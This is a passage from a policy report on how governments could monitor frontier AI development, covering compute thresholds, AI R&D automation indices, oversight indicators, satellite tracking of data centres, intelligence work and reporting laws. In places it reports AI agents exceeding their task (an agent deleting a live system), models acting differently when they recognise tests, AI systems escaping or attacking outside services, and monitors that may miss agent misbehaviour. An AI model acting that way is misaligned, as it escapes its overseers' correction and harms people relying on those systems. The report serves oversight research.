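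An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At an assumed utilisation of one third, a cluster of 30,000 H100s performs 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × ⅓ = 10¹⁹ operations per second. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it uses 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That falls just short of the 10²⁶ threshold common in American laws and bills, though it is far above the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. With utilisation of 40 per cent instead of a third, the same chips would perform 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days and exceed the American threshold. A monitor who knew the exact number of chips and the dates would still need the utilisation rate, which only the company can measure well. The number format also matters, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

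Inspectors can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 29 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.9 × 10¹³), or 8.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the first estimate. If a company reported the figures for both estimates and the results differed by a factor of three, an inspector could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

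Legislators have practical reasons for using a number like this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that compute is a large part of frontier laboratories' spending, and that spending more on it has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers have fitted "scaling laws", equations that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. A company has to plan its compute before training starts, so it can report a large run before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested.

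Officials can set a compute threshold with existing methods. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technological hurdle to defining one, but thought thresholds based on capabilities still needed significant work.

But training compute doesn't capture everything that makes a model powerful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett points out that a developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Engineers may also learn to train a dangerous model across separate clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have many more clusters to track.

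### Barnett's study of algorithmic innovations

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half of a sample of innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s.

He listed 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. These models were among the best openly available when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in that paper, and calculated the combined speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fallen within various limits.

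A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, and so would a limit on total operations set at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer, the design used in most of today's language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. These innovations could still need a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

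The inventors probably used more compute than Barnett counted, because papers rarely report failed experiments and many leave out the later work needed to show that an idea holds up at scale. He also had to exclude secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with everything developers do after pre-training. But the inventors weren't trying to save chips, and people working under a limit could run fewer machines for longer or abandon weak experiments sooner.

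Compute requirements have also been rising. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, total operations grew about 2.5 times a year and hardware capacity about 2.1 times a year. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to detect than eight. But this is a long extrapolation from 36 data points, so a monitoring body shouldn't plan around it.

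### Measuring how much AI research AI does

AI R&D automation has recently changed faster than almost anything else a monitor could track. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of this automation, along with figures on how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its compute.

The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty research tasks and rated how far current AI automated each one. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the levels, which run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

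By this definition, Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

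Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its models led. People would struggle to read that many records, so using AI is reasonable, but a model may overrate work done by a system much like itself. An outsider also can't tell whether a rise in the index comes from a change in the work or from a new version of the rating model. Outside engineers could check the ratings by scoring a few hundred of the same tasks without seeing Claude's, and repeat this whenever the rating model changes.

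The index doesn't measure the speed of research either. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI help with collaborative tasks could raise this figure, and time spent correcting AI's mistakes could lower it.

#### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, tried to measure the acceleration of AI R&D itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's blog commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the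 acceleration.

The evidence of a speed-up is stronger than it was in August, when Epoch AI's benchmarking found none. Part of the difference seems to come from unreleased models. Thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A government that tested only released products would have noticed the acceleration late.

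Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

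Asking employees how much AI helps them takes less work. But when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May, it concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

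#### Indicators of weak oversight

Faster research is not dangerous in itself and may also speed up safety work. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 measures, several of which concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. A company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a closed copy of its research environment and record how often its checks catch the attempt. It could count real cases of AI systems subverting research or hiding misbehaviour. It could also list every action agents may take without a person's approval, which would cost very little.

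They suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Their candidates include the number of subversion incidents, AI's part in high-stakes decisions such as what to train next, and how a company divides its compute. If a larger share goes to running models inside the company, AI may be doing more of the research.

Anthropic has published some figures on oversight. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August. Automated monitoring blocked over 20,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. Software also flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.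 Testing the monitor with planted sabotage would help to show which.

Nobody has settled how high these numbers can safely go. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the other company it discusses had proposed levels at which the metrics would trigger limits. It also describes defect counts as a lagging indicator, since somebody has to find the defects first.

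Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest one possible level in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They recommend that governments reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress once AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. If "leading" counts as substantial automation and Anthropic's index keeps rising by about four points a month, the company will reach that level in early 2027.

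### Capability tests as warning signs

A capability test scores a model on a difficult or hazardous task, such as breaking into a practice network, finding the fault in a laboratory protocol or finishing a long programming job alone. These tests come closest to measuring what people fear, at least for misuse.

IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did significantly better than human virologists at troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols. Matching experts in written answers can therefore no longer serve as a future warning level in biology, because models have already passed it. Written answers don't prove that a beginner could make a pathogen with a model's help, since laboratory work also requires manual skill and materials.

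A warning has to come before a dangerous capability is fully developed. Developers should therefore test partly trained versions of a model and set the warning threshold a step below the level they consider dangerous. They should also test a version that doesn't refuse requests, because a model that refuses to discuss a toxin may still contain the information needed to make it.

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR measures how long a skilled person needs for each task in a set, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The result is in hours, so people can understand it without knowing the individual tasks.

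### How indicators fail

Models quickly saturate capability tests, meaning that they score too high for the tests to separate better models from worse ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models could reproduce the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, finds that models now saturate in months some tests designed to stay hard for years. Chan and colleagues mention that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of the company's cyber evaluations.

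The time horizon has the same problem. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, about the most its existing tasks could measure. Besides the 50 per cent level, Sarma and colleagues propose reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's measurements become uncertain. A government that adopted this trigger would therefore need new tasks to tell whether a model had reached it. Fifty such tasks, each tried once by a skilled person at $150 an hour, would cost $600,000 for the human comparison alone. A body with IFP's proposed budget could afford that, though preparing the tasks would take months.

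Chan and colleagues warn that models adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test, so tests may understate how the models would misbehave in real work. A monitor should take a bad result very seriously, treat a clean one as weak reassurance, and check both against records of what the model did in ordinary use.

Companies also adapt to indicators, often without lying. A developer can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay below a 10²⁶ threshold. It can keep a task at AL4 on Anthropic's scale by paying someone to click "approve" on work that nobody has read. Anthropic said that about 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute went to safety in one July week. If regulators made that figure a target, any company could raise its own share by renaming projects. Companies also choose which figures to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that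 evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

It helps to pair indicators so that the same trick can't improve both. If regulators count only incidents, a company can lower its total by looking for them less carefully. But if regulators also measure how often the company's checks catch planted sabotage, that rate should fall as soon as the company looks less carefully.

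### A sample set for the narrow scheme

For the dozen frontier developers in the narrow scheme, ten indicators could cover all five families. The trigger levels below are illustrative, and no law uses this set. Crossing a trigger level would lead to questions and perhaps a visit, but not a penalty, because companies will stop reporting accurately if they expect to be punished for it.

| Indicator | Trigger | Reason for the level |
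|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and more than three times the company's largest so far | 10²⁶ alone will soon catch routine runs, and a big jump makes the result harder to predict |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Falls tenfold within six months | Faster than the top of Barnett's range, which is just under eightfold in six months |
| Share of AI R&D that AI leads | 50 per cent, or a rise of 15 points in three months | RAND's suggested level, or growth faster than Anthropic's in 2026 |
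| Actions AI agents may take without approval | First permission to start a large training run, alter safeguards or switch off monitoring | An agent's mistake here could disable the means of correcting it |
| Planted sabotage that the company's checks catch | Below 90 per cent, or a drop of 10 points | A guess until companies have run several rounds |
| Cyber and biological capability, tested without refusals | First unaided completion of a whole hazardous task, such as taking over a defended practice network | Models already beat experts on some written tests |
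| Autonomy | Succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours | Beyond METR's present range but well short of a project lasting several weeks |
| AI systems escaping, attacking outsiders or hiding their actions | One confirmed case | Such cases have already led to attacks on outside services |
| Promised tests and published figures | One that disappears or changes definition without explanation | Very cheap to check, and hard to excuse |
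| Customers with access to reduced safeguards | Each new customer | The buyer's purpose matters most here, and the list is short |

Several triggers depend on change as well as size. All twelve companies do frontier work, so a large absolute number mostly confirms that they belong on the list, while an unusual jump gives officials a reason to ask about a specific company. The customer indicator applies only to buyers who get a model with weaker protections, so the companies don't have to name their other customers.

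The set leaves out headcount, electricity use, the number of published papers and staff surveys. Officials can collect some of these cheaply as background, but it is hard to name a level of any of them that should prompt an inspector to make inquiries. The set also leaves out a combined danger score, because the section on false alarms below covers how to combine indicators.

If each company passed three triggers a year, the monitoring body would open 36 inquiries a year, or three a month, which would be manageable with about 15 staff for each company. If each company passed ten triggers a year, some of the trigger levels would be too low, and officials would start to ignore them.

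The levels also need expiry dates. A reasonable rule would cancel each level after six months unless the monitoring body had reviewed the latest results and set it again. The autonomy trigger would probably be the first to be dropped, since 40 hours may be an ordinary score by the time the tasks to measure it are built.

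## What can be learned without a company's cooperation

An outsider can follow only a few of the ten indicators in the sample set without the company's help. Anyone can notice when a company stops publishing a figure it promised, and a data centre's power supply gives some idea of how large a training run it could handle. But the results of planted sabotage tests and the share of research led by AI normally stay inside the company. Open-source intelligence, meaning conclusions drawn from information anyone can lawfully obtain, is still worth collecting because it costs little and officials can use it to check what companies tell them.

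The table runs from the least intrusive source to the most. Its timings are rough judgements.

| Source | What it can reveal | How soon | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, code and patents | Methods, topics, who works with whom | Weeks or months after the work for papers, usually 18 months after filing for patents | Work that the company keeps to itself |
| Job advertisements and staff movements | New specialisms, growth, new offices | Often months before a project produces anything | What the new staff actually do |
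| Government contracts and company filings | Customers, investors, total spending | Days to a year after the event | Individual research projects |
| Power, planning and construction records | Location, electricity supply, generators | Often a year or more before a site opens | Who will use the site, and for what |
| Satellite images | Building progress, cooling, turbines | From the first groundwork | Anything indoors |
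| Financial and chip-trade records | Who bought hardware, and from whom | Weeks or months, mostly for governments only | What the hardware computes |
| Secret intelligence | Plans, intentions, unpublished results | Possibly before work begins | How much the agency has missed |

### Papers, patents and job advertisements

AI researchers often post their papers free online before peer review, so a government can analyse much of the field's output with software. Whittlestone and Clark note that journal data costs more. They prefer a constant stream of data on AI research to the usual practice of convening experts, which they consider too slow and ad hoc. But frontier developers publish few of their methods, so the papers reveal most about universities and companies that release their models openly.

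Patents arrive later, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. Even at the low end of Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold in that time. A patent may help an investigator work out who invented a method, but it will rarely give early warning of it.

Job advertisements are more timely because a company usually has to advertise before it can hire. If a language-model company advertises for virologists, it has taken an interest in biology. It could be building a product for drug companies or, more reassuringly, recruiting people to test its models for hazards. One advertisement isn't enough to tell which, but a year of them would show whether the company was hiring a few safety testers or staffing a whole laboratory.

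Professional profiles and the affiliations on papers also show when researchers change employers. If several specialists in one hazardous subject joined the same unknown company within a few weeks, an official would have good reason to call the company. Tracking these moves means collecting information about named people, which the section on researchers' rights discusses.

### Two censuses of general-AI projects

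Researchers have used public sources to try to list every project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first such list was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, which Seth Baum compiled in 2017. Baum went through eleven technical surveys, eight years of the field's main journal and seven years of its conference proceedings, and searched the web by keyword. He found 45 projects in 30 countries.

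Three years later, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. The new survey found 72 projects in 37 countries.

The number of projects had hardly changed since 2017, although the second survey's published total was more than 50% higher than the first's. The second survey used a wider search, which found 70 projects that had been active in 2017, including at least 25 that the first survey had missed. An official who compared the two totals without checking the method would have wrongly reported rapid growth.

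A project counted as active if there was any public evidence of work on it in the previous three years. For each one, the researchers recorded the type of institution, country, size, stated goals, any work on safety and any military connections. They looked for military connections on project websites and in the acknowledgements of papers. They found nine, mostly involving basic research, and no large government project. This is weak evidence about secret programmes, since armed forces often classify their research.

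A census is least complete for the newest projects, which an early-warning body most wants to find. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that a project founded in 2016 might not open its website until 2018, so a 2017 survey could not have found it. They also searched mainly in English and called their total a lower bound.

The census left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. As a result, it mostly excluded the line of research that has since produced the frontier models. The four largest projects on the list were OpenAI and DeepMind, which later became frontier developers, and two efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, which were in the same size class by staff numbers.

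The census also found many groups that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so, and the researchers listed these separately. Appearing in a census is therefore poor evidence that a project is dangerous. A census would be more useful for drawing up the middle scheme's list of several hundred organisations, if somebody repeated it with the same method and searched in more languages.

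### Filings, contracts and permits

Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish accounts every quarter, including their total investment in buildings and equipment. The total doesn't separate a cluster for training AI from ordinary cloud computing, and private companies publish much less. Suppliers' accounts can fill part of the gap. A listed chipmaker has to disclose when a single customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

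Government contracts are one of the few public sources of information about intended use. They may show that a company has sold a model to an army or police force, and sometimes what the buyer wants it to do. Private sales rarely leave a similar public record.

A company that builds a large data centre needs land, electricity and often permission to run generators. Utilities and local authorities keep records of all three, many of them public. Because a permit shows only what a company is allowed to build, analysts compare permits with images of the site to see what has been built.

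### Ajman and Colossus from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this approach on two sites, a data centre that the company Khazna is building at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee.

To identify a data centre's equipment, an analyst needs images in which each pixel covers about 50 centimetres or less. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and often has a flat, pale roof. A warehouse can look similar, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges, whereas a data centre has electrical and cooling equipment there. Substations look like open grey lots with transformers and thin steel frames. Gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, while backup generators look like rows of small plain boxes. Cooling towers have a few large fans each,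 and air-cooled chillers have many small ones.

#### What Khazna announced and what the images show

In October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt site with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said that work had begun and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. A free satellite image from the day before the announcement, with pixels ten metres across, confirms that work had begun. It shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards, but an analyst could not have told from it that a data centre was coming.

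Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east, and part of the foundation was still exposed in late August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If Khazna meant the metal frame visible from above, the announcement was at least four months early.

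By April, Khazna was also promising only the first phase for December 2026. That schedule is much closer to the 18 to 30 months that most data centres take. Anyone who had relied on the original announcement would have expected a working site more than a year too soon. The company had exaggerated its progress, probably for publicity, so the images were less alarming than its statements.

#### Power and turbines at Colossus

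At Colossus, analysts could combine images with records from the local utility. In July 2024 the utility published a satellite picture marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and the site of a future 150-megawatt one. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, suggesting another 150 megawatts. The utility confirmed this in a May 2025 statement, giving a total of 300 megawatts.

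The estimate from the cooling equipment was much rougher. Epoch AI's method, which converts the number and type of cooling units into power, put Colossus at 200 to 500 megawatts. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that is enough for about 130,000 to 330,000 chips. The site's stated capacity is 200,000 chips, which would need 300 megawatts. At the speed of an H100 and one-third utilisation, the smaller number of chips would reach the usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 27 days, and the larger in about 11. This is accurate enough to decide that a site deserves attention, but it doesn't show whether anyone has trained a model of that size there.

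Pictures also revealed a possible breach of the rules. According to the study, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12. Local residents were worried about pollution, but a monitor could use the same pictures to notice that a site was drawing far more power than its permits suggested.

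#### Limits and cost

Some researchers doubt that such images reveal much about computing power. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all hard to determine from them. The federation's study accepts that ordinary images can't show equipment indoors, although pictures taken during construction may reveal the planned layout of the racks. Images are also much better for following a known building site than for finding an unknown one or monitoring a finished facility, where a full car park shows only that people have come to work. Thermal images could help to show whether a site is running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the study leaves thermal imaging for future research.

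A recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, monthly images of the 24 data centres in the narrow scheme would cost $576,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of that scheme's budget. A government could afford this, though an amateur group might struggle to. Trained analysts would probably be harder to get than the images.

### Epoch AI's map of data centres

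Epoch AI applies the same methods on a larger scale. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that at first covered 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States. An older Epoch database of computing clusters relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports. For the new one, researchers find sites through news and images, then estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from images and permits.

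The map now covers sites outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a 2026 report on a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. An outside group can thus give policymakers an approximate figure for a Chinese site without access to Huawei.

Epoch often needs several kinds of evidence for a single entry. It used land-use maps, turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where some of the computers are in weatherproof tents. For xAI's second Colossus site, it used Elon Musk's posts and pictures of turbines across the state border in Mississippi to conclude that 110,000 chips were running. That figure relies partly on posts by the company's owner, so it isn't an independent check on his claims.

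Large building projects give useful warning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites on the map take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A monitoring body that spotted the groundwork would have time to ask who the customer was and what safeguards it planned. But watching construction gives no warning when a company starts a dangerous project in a data centre that has been running for years.

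#### Coverage, error and unknown users

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch on the weaknesses of its map. In November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Small or dispersed work may escape notice altogether.

A site's true cooling capacity may be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. An estimate of 300 megawatts could mean 150 or 600, a fourfold range. The sample set of indicators has a trigger for training runs more than three times as large as the company's previous record. An official couldn't determine from cooling equipment alone whether a company had the hardware for such a jump.

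Trackers also disagree with each other. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research company SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. The federation's study doesn't resolve such disagreements, because its author had worked on Epoch's map and used Epoch's estimates for Colossus.

Epoch often can't tell whose project it is looking at, which is the most serious gap for anyone monitoring research. It says that even a perfect analysis of a building may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from cloud companies, and the arrangements for a particular site are sometimes secret. A developer may also use several sites or share one with other developers. A government could find out who uses a site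 by asking the cloud company, which is one reason to require reports from suppliers as well as developers.

### Following the chips and the money

In chip accounting, an analyst estimates how many AI chips factories have made, subtracts those in known data centres and those that have broken or been retired, and looks for the rest. Inspectors keep similar accounts for nuclear material.

If the world had 10 million high-end chips and an analyst could account for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for a frontier training run. Public data is far less accurate than that. Epoch's map covered only 15 per cent of capacity, though most of the rest was probably in ordinary commercial use. Customs statistics don't help much because they generally group AI servers with other computers.

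Governments can learn more than the public because they can see export licences, tax records and bank reports. They could look for a company with no obvious product that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on servers. But many of the companies they found would be legitimate new cloud businesses.

### Open sources and loss of control

The evidence so far concerns companies and their equipment. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether outsiders could detect an AI system operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI, computer security and open-source investigation, and identified 12 kinds of observable trace, which they rated for feasibility and value.

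They consider two scenarios. In one, an AI agent escapes and acquires resources by itself, which would take abilities that they think current systems haven't fully demonstrated. In the other, an institution deploys an agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. In their example from December 2025, an Amazon Web Services agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They want monitors to focus on the second scenario first because it needs no new capability.

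Only two of the 12 traces rate highly for both feasibility and value. The first is user-published conversations in which an AI system disobeys, manipulates or pursues its own aims. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents from such transcripts. The second is output that goes far beyond the task or is very sophisticated for a trivial goal.

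Both kinds of evidence come mostly from products that people already use. They can alert a monitor to a bad habit in a released model, and perhaps in its successor, but they don't cover internal deployment.

The interviewees had most confidence in watching network traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. An escaped agent that depended on such a model would have to keep contacting one of them. Bollinger and colleagues rate this method as moderately feasible and say that outsiders can use it without privileged access. But they describe it as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications, and concede that many of the most informative records belong to private companies. They rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections or copies of an agent as low unless a regulator can obtain such records. Monitoring traffic looks much more practical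 for a government working with cloud providers than for volunteers.

Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easy to collect but only moderately valuable. They might show that an institution is handing more and more decisions to AI without having chosen to.

According to the study, open-source methods are complementary and can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The study also had no confirmed case on which to test its framework. It appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which would make a good first test. Investigators could check which of the 12 traces were visible from outside, and when.

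### What intelligence agencies would add

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into computers, so they can learn about a company's unpublished plans and results. Several recent proposals call for them to pay far more attention to AI. (The section on assessors and whistleblowers covers insiders who come forward openly.)

IFP recommends that American agencies learn where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it, by combining intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip accounting. It compares this with the way the agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors. IFP argues that inspecting declared data centres is of little use if a country might have large undeclared ones. It also thinks governments may need an agreement before better verification technology is ready,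 since by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on that technology.

A companion recommendation would create a joint team from several agencies to study China's AI industry, including its regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers and chip companies. Analysts would receive the raw reports and warn senior officials of imminent dangers. Both recommendations concern foreign developers, so they would do little to help the American government learn about American companies.

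Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the CIA's journal that current spies may not recognise useful information about AI when they hear it. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) proposes basic AI training for all officers who recruit sources, and lists loss-of-control incidents, model security and the evasion of export controls among the subjects they should ask about. He thinks some AI researchers are troubled enough by their work to talk for reasons other than money or patriotism.

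He also warns that AI makes it easier for a source to invent plausible reports and supporting documents. An analyst can check a claim about a new data centre against satellite images, but there may be no outside evidence against which to check a claim about a new training method, even though that claim could matter more. The section on false alarms discusses what has happened when agencies trusted bad sources.

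#### Detecting a rival's project in order to stop it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the most ambitious role for espionage. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI capable of dominating it, so each would sabotage the other's project first, and the threat of sabotage would deter both. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading states' position.

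The plan depends on detection, since a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues think detection would be fairly easy, because one previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone's software would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. That was plausible in 2025, but it may become less so as developers improve their security. IFP wants American agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies. Better security would keep dangerous models away from thieves, but it would also make it harder for a rival government to see that a project was harmless.

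Spies would also have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want states to supplement espionage with inspections, possibly by machine inspectors like those Shulman proposed. The need for inspections weakens their claim that deterrence can work without lengthy negotiations, because states would first have to agree on what inspectors may see. The harm from acting on an uncertain report depends on how the government responds. Questioning a company by mistake wastes a few days of work, while sabotaging a foreign data centre by mistake could start a war.

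## Reports that companies and their suppliers must make

Governments can learn little from satellite images and job advertisements about what a company's models do inside its own offices, so they have to ask the company, and they can require it to answer. By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws requiring reports from frontier developers, though two of the state laws don't take effect until January 2027.

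### What a reporting duty must specify

A usable reporting requirement specifies who must report, what triggers a report, what it must contain, when it is due, who receives it, how the recipient can check it, and what penalty a company faces for not filing.

Legislators' most important choice is what triggers a report, which can be a plan (such as one for a large training run), a set date or an incident. Reports on plans give the longest warning, but they describe a model that nobody has built yet. Scheduled reports produce the series of comparable figures that monitoring needs, but an event the day after a quarterly report may go unreported for three months. Incident reports arrive quickly only if the definition of an incident is clear enough for the engineer on call to apply without legal advice.

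A deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Suppose an engineer sees odd network traffic on a Monday, a team works out by Friday that an AI agent caused it, and two weeks later the company's lawyers decide that the event meets the legal definition. Depending on which of these events the rule counts from, a 72-hour limit could run out on the first Thursday, the following Monday or three weeks after the engineer saw the traffic.

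Whoever receives the reports needs staff who understand them and the power to ask for more. Without that power, officials can't tell whether a quarter passes without any reports because nothing happened or because something went unreported.

### Five sets of rules compared

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American reporting duty and introduced the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, it required companies to tell the Commerce Department about very large training runs, the security of the resulting weights and the results of safety tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun compelling such reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to require them regularly, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

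States then wrote their own laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, and Illinois followed with SB 315. The three laws share a "core regulatory template", according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The state columns below follow the wording of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the AI Act with its voluntary code of practice.

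| | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 | Model duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, owners of very large clusters | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
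| Triggers | Planned or current training, owning a cluster | Release, each quarter, critical safety incident | As California, plus a statement every two years | As California, plus a yearly statement and audit | Reaching the threshold, release, serious incident |
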